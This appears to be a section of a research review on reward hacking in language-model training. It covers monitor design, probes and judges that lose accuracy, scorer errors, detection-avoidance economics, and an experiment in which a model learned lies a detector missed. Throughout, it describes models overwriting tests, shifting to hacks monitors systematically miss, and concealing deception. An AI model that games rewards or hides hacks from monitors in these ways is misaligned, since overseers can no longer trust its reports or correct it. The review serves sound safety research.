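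In *Minimizing resurgence of destructive behavior using behavioral momentum theory*, Fisher, Greer and colleagues (2018) deliberately produced resurgence in four autistic children and teenagers who hurt themselves and others. In the first phase, destructive behaviour earned a reward, either attention or a favourite item. In the second, only asking for the reward earned it. In the third, neither did, although the therapist still gave the reward occasionally, regardless of what the child had done.

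Each child went through these phases under two conditions, marked by different therapists and colours. In the rich condition, rewards became available often and treatment was short. In the lean condition, the wait between rewards was at least four times as long, and treatment had three times as many sessions. For Erica, who was 16, a reward became available about every 5 seconds in the rich condition and every 23 seconds in the lean one. The table gives the average number of destructive acts per minute.

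| Participant | Rich: while asking paid | Rich: after it stopped paying | Lean: while asking paid | Lean: after it stopped paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erica | 1.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Corey | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Jaden | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Derek | 7.3 | 8.3 | 7.3 | 7.8 |

These averages understate the change, because the treatment figures include early sessions in which the behaviour was still falling. Treatment ended only after two sessions in a row with at least 85 per cent less destructive behaviour than at the start. By then, Derek's rate was at most about 1.1 acts per minute in the rich condition and 3.3 in the lean one, so his behaviour returned strongly in both.

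Fisher and Greer later helped to pool this experiment with three related ones. *Relative effects of four resurgence‐mitigation strategies informed by behavioral momentum theory* (Mitteer, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) compared data from 24 children, leaving out three who had shown no meaningful resurgence. Rewarding the problem behaviour less often before treatment reduced resurgence most as a proportion of the original behaviour, both on its own and when combined with leaner rewards for asking and longer treatment.

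Part of the benefit may come from measuring the final rate as a percentage of the original rate. Derek went from 7.3 to 8.3 acts per minute in the rich condition and from 22.0 to 7.8 in the lean one. His final rates were similar, but the first was 114 per cent of his original rate and the second was 35 per cent.

Teaching people several ways to ask is a less certain remedy. Loder-Lafferty and colleagues studied eight participants and found no consistent difference in resurgence between those who had learned one way to ask and those who had learned several, though the second group kept asking for longer.

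The theory behind the 2018 experiment attributes resurgence partly to the setting. Rewards for asking suppress the destructive behaviour while they last, but they also strengthen the link between that behaviour and the place where the rewards arrive, which makes the behaviour more persistent later. GRPO has no such mechanism, because reinforcing honest answers leaves less probability for hacks.

A training run could still show something like resurgence for a simpler reason. Mitteer and colleagues define resurgence broadly, as the return of a previously rewarded response when current rewards get worse. If a developer switches to harder problems, honest attempts succeed less often, so any hack the model still occasionally produces becomes relatively more rewarding. In the clinic, the old behaviour returned even though it was no longer rewarded. The incentive to return to hacking would be stronger,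 because an undetected hack would still earn the full reward.

### Easier problems in the coding environment

Wong and colleagues tested the effect of difficulty by training on three sets of 992 LeetCode problems each. The hard set, which they used in their other coding experiments, excluded every problem that the untrained model always solved, and the model's starting success rate on it was 20 per cent. The medium set was a random selection from the full pool, with a starting success rate of 38 per cent. The easy set contained the easiest problems in the pool, with a starting success rate of 49 per cent.

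These figures are probably shares of individual attempts, although the researchers call them pass@16. If pass@16 had its usual meaning, each problem would score either 0 or 100 per cent, and removing the problems that scored 100 would leave an average of 0, not 20 per cent.

Without monitoring, all ten runs on the hard problems ended in hacking, compared with six of ten on the easy ones. If difficulty made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 9 per cent of the time, so this comparison is weak evidence by itself. Hacking also began about 70 steps later on average with the easy problems, and that delay is much less likely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). Easier problems reduced hacking in monitored runs as well.

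The break-even formula doesn't explain why four unmonitored runs avoided hacking, because hacks earned more reward than honest work on both sets. GRPO's normalisation may explain it. If a group of sixteen answers contains one successful hack and fifteen honest attempts, the hack's reward exceeds the group average by less when more of the honest attempts succeed.

| Honest successes out of 15 | Advantage of the hack | Average advantage of honest attempts |
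|---|---|---|
| 0 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 3 | +1.73 | −0.12 |
| 8 | +0.88 | −0.06 |
| 12 | +0.48 | −0.03 |
| 15 | 0 | 0 |

With three honest successes, roughly the starting rate on the hard set, training reinforces the hack about twice as strongly as it does with eight. If every honest attempt succeeds, training doesn't reinforce the hack at all. A run of 400 steps goes through the 992 problems between six and seven times, so the model can improve on many of them before a hack has spread. Hacks then have less of an advantage on each problem the model has learned to solve reliably. On this account, the outcome depends on whether the model learns to solve the problems before it learns to hack them, which is more likely when the problems are easier.

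The average success rate may then matter less than the number of problems the model can't solve. If a model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, its success rate is 50 per cent, but a lone hack on an unsolved problem gets the largest possible advantage. If it solves every problem half the time, its success rate is the same, but no hack is reinforced that strongly. Replacing unsolvable problems should therefore help more than making solvable ones easier. The easy set probably did some of both, so this experiment can't separate the two effects.

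An experiment with partial credit gives the explanation some support. Wong and colleagues rewarded answers in proportion to the number of tests they passed, which raises the average payoff of honest attempts without making the problems easier. The first 50 hacks in each run received a smaller average advantage than under all-or-nothing rewards, and hacking took longer to take over after the first hack. But the overall delay was not statistically significant, and hacking eventually reached about the same level.

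Partial credit may have helped less because it reduces a hack's advantage by less than full successes do. If seven of fifteen failed attempts pass half the tests and the rest pass none, a successful hack has an advantage of +2.36, compared with +3.87 if all fifteen pass none and +0.88 alongside eight full successes.

How the researchers counted hacking could also explain some of the difference between the easy and hard sets. They classified a run as hacking when hacks outnumbered correct answers, and they counted an answer that overwrote the tests as a hack only if its solution was wrong. If a model overwrote the tests every time but still tried to solve each problem, hacks would outnumber correct answers by four to one when 20 per cent of its solutions were correct, but the run would not count as hacking when 55 per cent were. The researchers also compared all the models on the same test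 problems after training, which is a fairer comparison, but the figures of 60 and 100 per cent describe behaviour during training.

To check whether easy problems only postpone hacking, Wong and colleagues continued all the runs on the easy set from 400 to 800 steps. Hacking rates on the test problems hardly changed, and none of the differences were statistically significant. If the easy problems had only delayed hacking by about 70 steps, it should have shown up by then. The result is consistent with these runs having settled into either hacking or not hacking, though it doesn't rule out a much longer delay. The researchers did not extend the runs on the medium and hard sets.

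Another objection is that a model learns less from easy problems. GRPO provides no training signal on a problem when all sixteen answers pass, and developers usually want a model to improve on problems it can't yet solve. In this experiment, though, models trained on the easy set solved about 4 percentage points more of the test problems than models trained on the hard set, even when they hacked (p = 0.03). Hacking had reduced the ability of the models trained on the hard set more, so this does not show that models would learn more from easy problems if hacking were impossible. Some test problems may also have been in the easy set, since the researchers drew it from the full pool and do not mention removing them.

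Easier data had mixed effects in the other two environments. In the medical one, easier questions raised the starting success rate from 25 to 56 per cent. Even without a monitor, an honest answer then earned about 0.56 on average, slightly more than the 0.5 for agreeing with a patient's mistaken guess. Wong and colleagues combined these questions with better monitoring, and both changes helped bring the rate of agreement with mistaken patients down to that of models trained without the loophole. In the biography environment, replacing the 500 hardest of 1,496 subjects with easier ones slightly increased hacking when a probe was the monitor.

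Wong and colleagues recommend either easier data or curriculum learning, which usually means starting with easy problems and moving on to harder ones. A curriculum could protect a model while it learns, but the switch to harder problems would be risky. When the Qwen3 235B judge inspects every answer and the penalty equals the reward, honest work that succeeds 49 per cent of the time earns 0.13R more than hacking. If that success rate fell to 20 per cent, hacking would earn 0.16R more. A developer could reduce this risk by adding harder problems only as fast as the model learns to solve them, and by checking for hacks most closely just after each increase in difficulty.

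## Random and repeatable errors in a monitor

Easier problems raise the payoff of honest work, but hacking loses reward only when the monitor catches it. The break-even formula accounts for detection using recall, the average chance that the monitor catches a hack. A monitor with a recall of 0.7 may have a 30 per cent chance of missing any hack, or it may always catch some kinds of hack and never catch others. Recall is the same in both cases, but in the second, a model in training can come to rely on the hacks that the monitor never catches.

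### Two monitors with the same recall

Suppose a model uses two hacks in the coding environment. In 70 per cent of its hacks it replaces the tests with an empty function, and in 30 per cent with a function that prints results without checking them. Honest attempts succeed 35 per cent of the time, the penalty equals the reward, and the monitor inspects every episode and never flags honest work. With R set to 1, the average payoffs are:

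| Monitor | Empty function | Printing function | All hacks | Honest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses 30% of each hack at random | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Always misses the printing function | 0 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

Under both monitors, an honest attempt earns slightly more reward than the average hack. But if the monitor always misses the printing function, that hack keeps its full reward and earns nearly three times as much as an honest attempt. The next table shows the results of applying the replicator equation to both cases, starting with hacks in 1 per cent of answers and holding the honest success rate fixed. Time is in arbitrary units.

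| Time | Random misses: share of hacks | Random misses: recall | Repeatable misses: share of hacks | Repeatable misses: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 70% | 1.0% | 70% |
| 1 | 0.95% | 70% | 1.1% | 46% |
| 5 | 0.78% | 70% | 7.4% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 0.61% | 70% | 67% | Under 0.1% |

When a monitor's misses are repeatable, its recall falls to almost nothing because the mix of hacks shifts towards the kinds it misses. This happens even though the monitor still catches the same kinds of hack as it did at the start.

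A heavier penalty wouldn't help, because the monitor never applies it to the printing function. In the break-even formula, doubling the penalty makes up for halving the recall, but this holds only if the monitor has some chance of catching each kind of hack.

Coverage and recall differ in the same way, although they are interchangeable in the formula. A perfect monitor that inspects a random 70 per cent of episodes misses 30 per cent of every kind of hack. A monitor that inspects every episode with a recall of 0.7 has the same average detection probability, but it may never catch one kind of hack.

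Real monitors mostly make repeatable errors. A probe gives the same score whenever the model's activations are the same, and Wong and colleagues ran their language-model judges at a temperature of zero, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a study of noisy rewards, similarly describes the errors of language-model scorers as neither uniform nor independent, because the scorers' verdicts can depend on the order of the material and the phrasing of the prompt.

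### Simulated monitors against real ones

Wong and colleagues simulated monitors that flip a random share of the true labels, which makes it possible to test whether the kind of error matters. A model can't learn to avoid such a monitor, because whether each new answer's label is flipped is random. The simulated monitors were 90, 70 and 50 per cent accurate. The researchers ran each of them, the probe and the Qwen3 235B judge ten times, with a different random ordering of the training data each time.

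The simulated monitors with 70 and 90 per cent accuracy suppressed hacking at least as well as real monitors of the same or higher accuracy, and the models trained with them could solve at least as many problems. Wong and colleagues conclude that making a monitor robust may matter more than making it accurate.

However, accuracy makes the real monitors look better than they were, because it depends on the mix of answers and only about 37 per cent of the answers in the benchmark were hacks. The probe was right about 76 per cent of the time on that mix, but it would be right about 90 per cent of the time if no answers were hacks and 51 per cent if all of them were. Youden's index (J) doesn't depend on the mix. The table also gives the payoff gap at a success rate of 35 per cent and a penalty of 3.0. A positive gap means that hacking earns more.

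| Monitor | Accuracy | Recall | False-positive rate | J | Payoff gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 90% | 90% | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 | −0.45 |
| Simulated, 70% | 70% | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 | +0.75 |
| Simulated, 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | +1.95 |
| Probe | 76% | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.41 | +0.71 |
| Qwen3 235B judge | 86% | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0.64 | +0.04 |

By this measure, the probe was no better than the simulated 70 per cent monitor, and both fell well short of the break-even J of 0.65. The judge fell just short, so evasion may not be the only reason the two real monitors, the probe and the judge, failed.

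The judge's result is harder to explain by payoffs alone. Its J was 0.64, so it should have done clearly better than a simulated monitor with a J of 0.40, but it did not. Repeatable errors are a plausible reason. But the two monitors would also have similar results if most runs under both ended in hacking, and then we could learn little about the kind of error by comparing them.

A comparison between two monitors avoids this problem. Before training, GLM 5.1, another large language model, had a recall of 0.67 and a false-positive rate of 0.04, almost the same as Qwen3 235B. But models trained with GLM 5.1 as the monitor solved 19.4 per cent of the test problems, against 12.7 per cent for those trained with Qwen3 235B. GLM 5.1 also lost less accuracy during training. Error rates measured beforehand could not have predicted this difference, although Wong and colleagues note that they would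 need to test more monitors to confirm the pattern.

### An earlier probe that worked

By contrast, a probe penalty left almost no hacking in the same researchers' December 2025 experiments. Those three runs lasted 200 steps, half as long as the later ones. But unmonitored models in the same environment usually began hacking after 80 to 100 steps, so the shorter training probably doesn't explain the difference.

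The probes' training data is a more likely explanation. The earlier probe was trained on answers from models that already used this hack or a closely related one, whereas the later one was trained on examples of deception and flattery in unrelated settings. Wong and colleagues later trained a probe on hacks from three of their own unmonitored runs. Like the earlier probe, it suppressed hacking, both in repeats of those three runs, where hacking never took hold, and in seven runs with new seeds.

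The new probe was also much better on average, so its success doesn't show that the pattern of errors was decisive. In the benchmark it caught 92 per cent of hacks and, judging by its other scores, wrongly flagged about 5 per cent of honest answers. Its J was therefore about 0.87, well above break-even.

Random errors can also let hacking start by luck while hacks are rare. The errors average out only over many hacks, and by then the model may already have learned the hack. If a training step contains three hacks, a monitor that catches each with probability 0.9 will miss at least one 27 per cent of the time. In the December experiments, hacking seems to have started this way in one run with a simulated 90 per cent monitor. A few missed hacks at around step 50 raised the average reward for hacking above the average for all answers, and by step 100 hacks made up about a fifth of the answers.

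### How monitors lose accuracy during training

The two-hack example predicts that recall can fall without any change in the monitor, because the model uses more of the hacks that the monitor already misses. Evasion began this way in Wong and colleagues' runs with a probe penalty. The models first hacked in ways that the probe had misjudged from the start. Only after hacking was common did their internal activations shift in ways that lowered the probe's scores.

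In the biography environment, a probe's recall fell from 68 per cent on the benchmark's hacks to about 30 per cent on those that appeared as hacking became more common. If its false-positive rate stayed at the benchmark figure of 32 per cent, its J fell from 0.36 to slightly below zero, so its penalties no longer favoured honest work.

The accuracy of the Qwen3 235B judge also fell, by 43 per cent in three runs. When the researchers gave the answers from those runs to three judges that had played no part in the training, the accuracy of those judges fell by about a third. The models had learned to write hacks that several judges judged wrongly, though only one judge had affected the reward.

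The changing mix of answers could account for some of these losses. The Qwen3 235B judge misses hacks far more often than it flags honest answers, so if a run ended with nothing but hacks, the judge's accuracy would fall from 86 to 67 per cent even if its error rates stayed the same. That is less than half of the measured fall. For Kimi K2.5, one of the three judges not used in training, the same change would lower accuracy only from 92 to 87 per cent, so most of its loss must have another cause.

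A monitor can also get worse when the model isn't hacking. After the run in which false alarms at the loose probe threshold almost disappeared, Wong and colleagues tested the probe on a fixed set of known hacks, and its recall had dropped from 89 to 48 per cent. Training had removed the features that caused false alarms, along with some of what the probe needed to recognise real hacks. If the model had discovered the hack later, the probe would have missed about half of the cases.

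Letting a judge reason before giving its score was not a dependable remedy. It helped Qwen3 235B but made GLM 5.1 worse.

A second monitor helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If two monitors each miss 30 per cent of hacks independently, they both miss only 9 per cent, but if they miss the same hacks, the second adds nothing. The losses of the three judges not used in training suggest that judges share many weaknesses. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on noisy scorers, describes two attempts to combine judges while allowing for shared errors. According to the review, one helped, the other made only a small difference, and neither team tried its method in reinforcement learning.

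### Random and systematic errors in the scorer

Researchers have studied the difference between random and repeatable errors more closely in scorers than in monitors. A scorer that rewards a wrong answer has much the same effect on training as a monitor that misses a hack.

Random errors in a scorer seem to do limited harm. According to *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026), Plesner and colleagues (2026) reversed a random share of a scorer's verdicts and saw little damage with up to 15 per cent reversed. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study by Lv and colleagues that put the limit at 40 per cent. Reversing 15 per cent of verdicts leaves the scorer with a Youden's index (J′) of 0.7, and reversing 40 per cent leaves 0.2. Both are above zero, so these results agree with Rad and colleagues' finding that an informative but noisy scorer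 mostly slows training. With random reversals, no kind of wrong answer is more likely to earn the reward than a correct one.

Egashira and colleagues built scorers that made systematic errors instead. They trained two small language models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With a perfect scorer, the models' accuracy rose from about 20 per cent to about 90 per cent. The researchers then introduced one kind of error at a time into the scorer.

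| Scorer's error | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Reverses some verdicts at random | Slower improvement, similar final level |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower improvement, similar final level |
| Rejects correct answers written in English | Longer delay, then improvement |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right number | Stops improving early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Stops improving early |
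| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Falls almost to zero |

Wrongly rejecting correct answers did less lasting harm because the models could find other ways to give them. When the scorer rejected English, Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo added repetitive English words that caused the language-identification program to make mistakes.

Wrongly accepting answers was more serious, and its effects depended on what the models did to earn the reward. The words "Certainly" and "python" each guaranteed the reward. With "Certainly", the models put the word at the start of otherwise normal reasoning. With "python", they wrote imitation code followed by an invented result, which, unlike adding "Certainly", led to wrong answers.

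The collapse with "python" also shows a limit of J′ as a guide. The scorer accepted every correct answer, so J′ could never fall below zero, yet the model lost nearly all its ability. Wrong answers containing "python" always earned the reward and other wrong answers earned nothing, so training would favour the first kind. J′ averages over all wrong answers and therefore did not show this difference.

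Reducing the number of errors can make the outcome worse. Egashira and colleagues took the scorer that accepted numbers close to the right one and changed it to accept wrong answers on only one side, either too high or too low. This scorer accepted fewer wrong answers at the start of training, but the final results were worse, especially for OLMo. One-sided errors push the model steadily away from the right answer instead of leaving it roughly centred there, as two-sided errors do.

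Only some rewarded errors spread. The researchers repeated the word experiment with many short phrases, each of which appeared in 5 to 15 per cent of the untrained model's answers. Among phrases that tended to accompany wrong answers, the common ones led to collapse, while the rarer ones usually faded during training even though they guaranteed a reward. The researchers attribute the fading to a lack of reinforcement from correct answers. The rising success rate may also have contributed, because a guaranteed reward is a smaller advantage once most other answers are rewarded. Hacks in the coding environment took over despite starting out far rarer than any of these phrases, but honest attempts there failed much more often.

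Using a perfect scorer for one training step in ten was enough to rescue most of the runs in which accuracy had stopped improving. In the runs that collapsed, one step in ten only slowed the decline, but one in two prevented it. In most cases the models kept using the rewarded phrase and combined it with correct reasoning, so they earned the reward from both scorers.

### Wrong programs that pass weak tests

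The researchers planted the errors in these experiments. Zhang studied errors already present in MBPP, a widely used set of short Python exercises with about three tests each. With so few tests, some wrong programs pass, and they pass every time, so the errors are repeatable. But these programs are still honest attempts to solve the problem, with mistakes that the tests don't detect.

Zhang registered the main predictions in advance, then trained Qwen2.5-Coder, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 250 of the exercises in ten runs of 400 steps each. Five runs used the original tests for the reward, and five used a different set with about 105 tests per exercise. Zhang counted a reward as a possible error if the program passed the original tests but failed the larger set.

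Zhang checked all 2,821 such cases and found that the program was truly wrong in 47.57 per cent. In most of the others, the larger set of tests was at fault, as it sometimes rejected correct code or used invalid inputs. The 47.57 per cent figure is uncertain because many cases came from the same exercises, and its 95 per cent interval runs from 36 to 61 per cent. It also depended on judgement, and fell from 69 per cent as Zhang refined the rules for what counted as wrong.

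The scorer repeatedly rewarded faulty programs, but their share of rewarded answers did not measurably increase. Programs that passed only the original tests made up 14.5 per cent of rewarded answers in the first quarter of training and 15.2 per cent in the last, a difference within the margin of error. Of these programs, 49 per cent were truly wrong in the first half of training and 46 per cent in the second. On exercises the models had not trained on, those trained with the weaker tests scored only 0.2 percentage points lower. Zhang later ran 800-step experiments with two other small models and again found no growth, although the result for one of them could not rule out a modest increase.

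This limits the claim that training always amplifies rewarded errors. A test-overwriting hack spreads because it gets more reward than the honest attempts it competes with, most of which fail. A wrong program that passes weak tests gets exactly the same reward as a correct one. Under the replicator equation, both then grow at the same rate at the expense of programs that fail. Training can therefore increase the number of wrong programs even while their share of the rewarded programs stays constant.

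Unlike the test-overwriting hack, these mistakes also don't carry over between exercises, because a program that mishandles an unusual input in one is no use in the next. Zhang found that they made up 46 per cent of rewarded answers on exercises that a check before training had marked as having weak tests, and 2 per cent on the rest. Zhang also compared trained and untrained models on 11 groups of frequent errors. In nine of them, among programs that passed only the weak tests, the untrained models produced the characteristic wrong result at least as often as the trained ones, so training seems mostly to have kept mistakes that the models already made.

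In about 12 per cent of the groups in which any program passed the original tests, every program that passed was a possible error. All the positive reinforcement in those groups went to answers that failed the larger set, yet the share of such answers did not grow, which fits this account less well. The lack of a shared trick may explain this, but the experiment did not test that directly. The models were small and the exercises short, so Zhang makes no claim about larger models, which might find a general way to exploit weak tests.

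*Checking the Checkers* attributes much of the apparent disagreement in this field to the type of error studied, since the studies that found imperfect scorers harmless mostly used random errors. Rad and colleagues recommend estimating J′ early in training. That would detect a scorer that is already misleading, but not one that becomes misleading as the model's answers change. The review recommends measuring false positives and false negatives separately, at the start and end of training, on answers from the model being trained.

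## When hacking is displaced and when it is concealed

When a monitor keeps missing the same kinds of hack, a model in training can use a hack that the monitor usually catches, use one that it usually misses, or attempt the task honestly. A penalty can give honest work a higher expected reward than the easily caught hack and still leave the rarely caught hack with the highest expected reward. Training then reinforces the rarely caught hack, so it conceals hacking instead of displacing it with honest work.

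### Adding a hidden hack

Call a hack that the monitor usually catches an open hack, and one that it usually misses a hidden hack. Hiding has a cost, k, perhaps because the hidden hack passes the scorer less often or needs a longer answer. Suppose the monitor inspects every episode and flags open hacks with probability d₁, hidden hacks with probability d₂ and honest attempts with probability u. If a flag subtracts P and leaves the reward in place, the average payoffs are:

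- open hack: R − d₁P
- hidden hack: R − k − d₂P
- honest attempt: sR − uP

The table gives these payoffs for R = 1, s = 0.4, k = 0.1, d₁ = 0.8, d₂ = 0.2 and u = 0.05.

| Penalty (P) | Open hack | Hidden hack | Honest attempt | Best paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.40 | Open hack |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.38 | Hidden hack |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.36 | Hidden hack |
| 2 | −0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 | Hidden hack |
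| 4 | −2.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | Honest attempt |

The hidden hack overtakes the open one when P exceeds k/(d₁ − d₂), which is 0.17 here. Honest work overtakes the hidden hack only when

P > [(1 − s)R − k] / (d₂ − u)

which is 3.33. A developer who knew only about open hacks would apply the two-option formula and choose a penalty just above 0.8. At that penalty open hacks no longer pay more than honest work, but a hidden hack pays about twice as much as either.

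As in the two-option case, no penalty can make honest work earn more than the hidden hack if the monitor flags hidden hacks no more often than honest attempts. In practice the monitor must do a little better than that, because honest attempts earn nothing on average once the penalty reaches 8. For honest work to earn more than the hidden hack at a smaller penalty, the monitor must catch more than about 11 per cent of hidden hacks.

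A developer could instead change one of the other quantities. With the penalty equal to the reward, honest work would earn more reward than the hidden hack if the monitor caught 55 per cent of hidden hacks, if hiding reduced the reward by 0.45, or if honest attempts succeeded 75 per cent of the time (or slightly more in each case). If a monitor misses hacks at random, as Wong and colleagues' simulated monitors do, no hack can be hidden from it, because every hack is equally likely to be flagged.

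The hidden hack also has to appear in training before it can spread, so hacking may fall at first and then return. Suppose the penalty equals the reward, and a run starts with open hacks in 1 per cent of answers and hidden hacks in 0.01 per cent. The replicator equation gives the following path, with time in arbitrary units and the honest success rate held at 0.4.

| Time | Answers that are hacks | Answers that the monitor flags |
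|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 5.7% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| 20 | 10% | 6.5% |
| 30 | 79% | 17% |

At time 10, both hacking and flags have fallen, so the penalty seems to have worked. By time 20, hacking is ten times as common as at the start, but the flag rate has hardly changed because most flags are still on honest answers.

### Fines and avoidance

In Becker's model of crime, the state chooses the probability of conviction. Later economists let offenders influence it too. *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement* (Malik, 1990) considers offenders who can take steps to make a fine less likely. Because those steps use up resources, the highest possible fine is no longer necessarily the best one.

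*Detection Avoidance* (Sanchirico, 2006) describes how a heavier sanction discourages an offence but also gives people who still commit it more reason to cover it up. A longer sentence for securities fraud, for example, deters some fraud and leads the remaining fraudsters to conceal theirs better. In the three-option example, a hidden hack earns 0.6P − 0.1 more than an open one at a penalty of P, so the gain from hiding rises from 0.2 at a penalty of 0.5 to 1.7 at a penalty of 3.

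An offender can usually choose how much effort to put into hiding. Sanchirico therefore replaces the single detection probability with a "menu" of probabilities, one for each level of effort. To see what this does to a penalty, suppose a hack has a detection probability of 0.8 when the model does nothing to hide it, and that each 0.1 spent on hiding cuts this probability to a quarter. With the other numbers unchanged, the best-paid hack at each penalty is as follows:

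| Penalty (P) | Spent on hiding | Detection probability | Payoff of the hack | Payoff of honest work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 7.2% | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.7% | 0.59 | −0.10 |

When the penalty rises tenfold, the detection probability falls to a tenth, so the average penalty per hack stays at 0.07. Only the extra hiding lowers the return from hacking, while false positives lower the return from honest work by 0.45. In this example, hacking returns at least 0.40 more than honest work at every penalty. A penalty of 3.33 could deter the single hidden hack in the earlier table, but no penalty here deters a learner that can keep improving its hiding.

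A heavier sanction doesn't make the offence more attractive, though. Sanchirico notes that an offender who already hides the optimal amount loses as much from a small increase in the sanction as if the amount of hiding were fixed. The loss is the increase multiplied by the current detection probability. At a penalty of 10, that probability is 0.7 per cent, so the loss is tiny, and smaller than the loss to honest work from a 5 per cent false-positive rate.

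*Detection avoidance and deterrence* (Langlais, 2006) extends Malik's model and finds that harsher enforcement can reduce arrests while increasing crime. The number of arrests would then be a misleading measure of crime, just as the number of flags can be a misleading measure of hacking in training. In the same model, the highest possible fine is still efficient if avoidance responds more to how often sanctions are imposed than to how severe they are. *The Social Desirability of Punishment Avoidance* (Tabbach, 2010) also defends maximal sanctions in some cases, and argues that the objection to them holds only when punishment consists entirely of fines.

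This disagreement arises partly because the economists count the time and money that offenders spend on avoidance as a loss to society, whereas a developer cares mainly about whether the model hacks. The economists' account of how offenders respond applies to training better than their advice on how large a fine should be. Tax evasion is especially close to the three-option case. Raskolnikov argues in *Crime and Punishment in Taxation* that, when penalties are the same, many taxpayers choose the schemes that the government finds hardest to detect. A fixed penalty per flag similarly favours whichever hack the monitor flags least.

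Sanchirico objects that penalising the cover-up gives people a reason to cover up the cover-up, and so on without end. He recommends relying more on investigations that make hiding less effective. If employees have reason to keep their own copies of documents, for instance, a company gains less by destroying its files. He adds that merely making avoidance harder can lead people to put more effort into it. In training, the equivalent is to improve the monitor on the hacks it misses, which raises d₂ without further reducing the payoff from honest work. In the table of payoffs, raising d₂ from 0.2 to 0.4 lowers the penalty needed from 3.33 to 1.43.

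### Training with a lie detector

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, ran an experiment in which an undetected lie received a higher reward than the truth. They built 65,000 examples, each with background notes for an AI assistant, a user's question about something in the notes, a true answer, and a lie that contradicts the notes. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened.

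The researchers trained a probe as the lie detector on 5 per cent of the examples and used it to help label most of the rest. They gave an undetected lie a reward of +2, the truth +1 and a detected lie −1. These rewards represent cheap reviewers who prefer the lie when nothing warns them, and expensive reviewers who check every flagged answer, so a false alarm doesn't lower the reward for a true answer.

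If the detector has a recall of t, the average lie earns

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

Telling the truth always earns a reward of 1, so it earns a higher reward than lying whenever t is above one third. By this calculation, a detector that catches half of all lies should be more than good enough.

Training used these rewards indirectly. For each pair of answers, a simulated reviewer chose one at random, with a probability that depended on the difference in reward. The reviewer chose an undetected lie over the truth 73 per cent of the time. Cundy and Gleave put the figure for a detected lie at 5 per cent, but their formula gives 12 per cent. Even with the higher figure, the reviewer would choose the truth more often than the lie at any recall above 38 per cent, so the random choices barely change the break-even point.

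The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model with 8 billion parameters, using either GRPO or direct preference optimisation (DPO). For GRPO, they first trained a separate reward model on the reviewers' choices to predict how good a new answer is. The language model wrote eight answers to each question, and the reward model scored them. DPO trains the language model on the fixed pairs of answers, without having it write new ones. The table shows three of the trained models.

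| Method | Recall of the detector | Average reward for a lie, by the formula | Lies after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57% | 0.29 | 93% |
| GRPO | 95% | −0.85 | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | −0.46 | 15% |

With the 57 per cent detector, lies received on average less than a third as much reward as the truth, but the model still learned to lie almost all the time. GRPO produced models that lied in over 85 per cent of their answers when the detector's recall was below roughly 70 to 75 per cent. The detector used in training flagged very few of those lies, so the model would have looked honest to a developer who relied on it.

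The model trained with the 95 per cent detector may have lied in fewer than 8 per cent of its answers. That figure comes from 100 answers, which another language model, GPT-4o, classified as true or deceptive. GPT-4o agreed with human labels 91 per cent of the time, so its mistakes could account for much of the 8 per cent.

The effect of KL regularisation depended on the detector's recall. With a detector that caught about 70 per cent of lies, undetected lies made up around 90 per cent of answers when the regularisation strength, β, was below 0.05, and the share of lies fell towards zero as β rose. With a 90 per cent detector, β mattered much less. Regularisation reduced lying because it kept the model close to a reference model that rarely lied. It would not give this protection if the reference model were already deceptive.

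The earlier formula for KL regularisation gives a rough idea of why β matters so much. An undetected lie earns 1 more than the truth, which multiplies the odds of telling one by e^(1/β). If such lies made up one answer in a thousand at the start, they would rise to 96 per cent of answers at β = 0.1, but only 13 per cent at β = 0.2 and under 1 per cent at β = 0.5. The starting rate is an assumption, and the formula ignores the reward model's errors.

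DPO kept the rate of lying below 25 per cent at realistic levels of recall, and the rate rose gradually as recall fell. Changing β made no clear difference. At 82 per cent recall, a model that lied as often as the reviewers preferred lies would lie about 17 per cent of the time, based on the researchers' percentages. The DPO model lied 15 per cent of the time. It seems to have learned how often reviewers preferred lies without learning which lies they preferred.

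### Why a detector above break-even was not enough

The calculation that put the break-even point at one third averages over all lies in the original examples, but a trained model could favour lies that the detector misses. Because the detector was fixed, such a lie would earn +2 every time, twice as much as the truth. In the three-option example, this corresponds to a hidden hack with a detection probability of zero and little or no extra cost. No penalty for detected lies can make it earn less reward than honesty.

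That explains the lying at 57 per cent recall, but it also predicts lying at 95 per cent recall, since that detector missed some lies too. Cundy and Gleave think the reward model accounts for part of the difference. GRPO used a reward model rather than the detector's verdicts directly. The reward model had to learn from the reviewers' choices which lies the detector missed, and a better detector left fewer examples to learn from. With 58,500 pairs for this stage of training, about 25,000 lies go undetected at 57 per cent recall and about 2,900 at 95 per cent.

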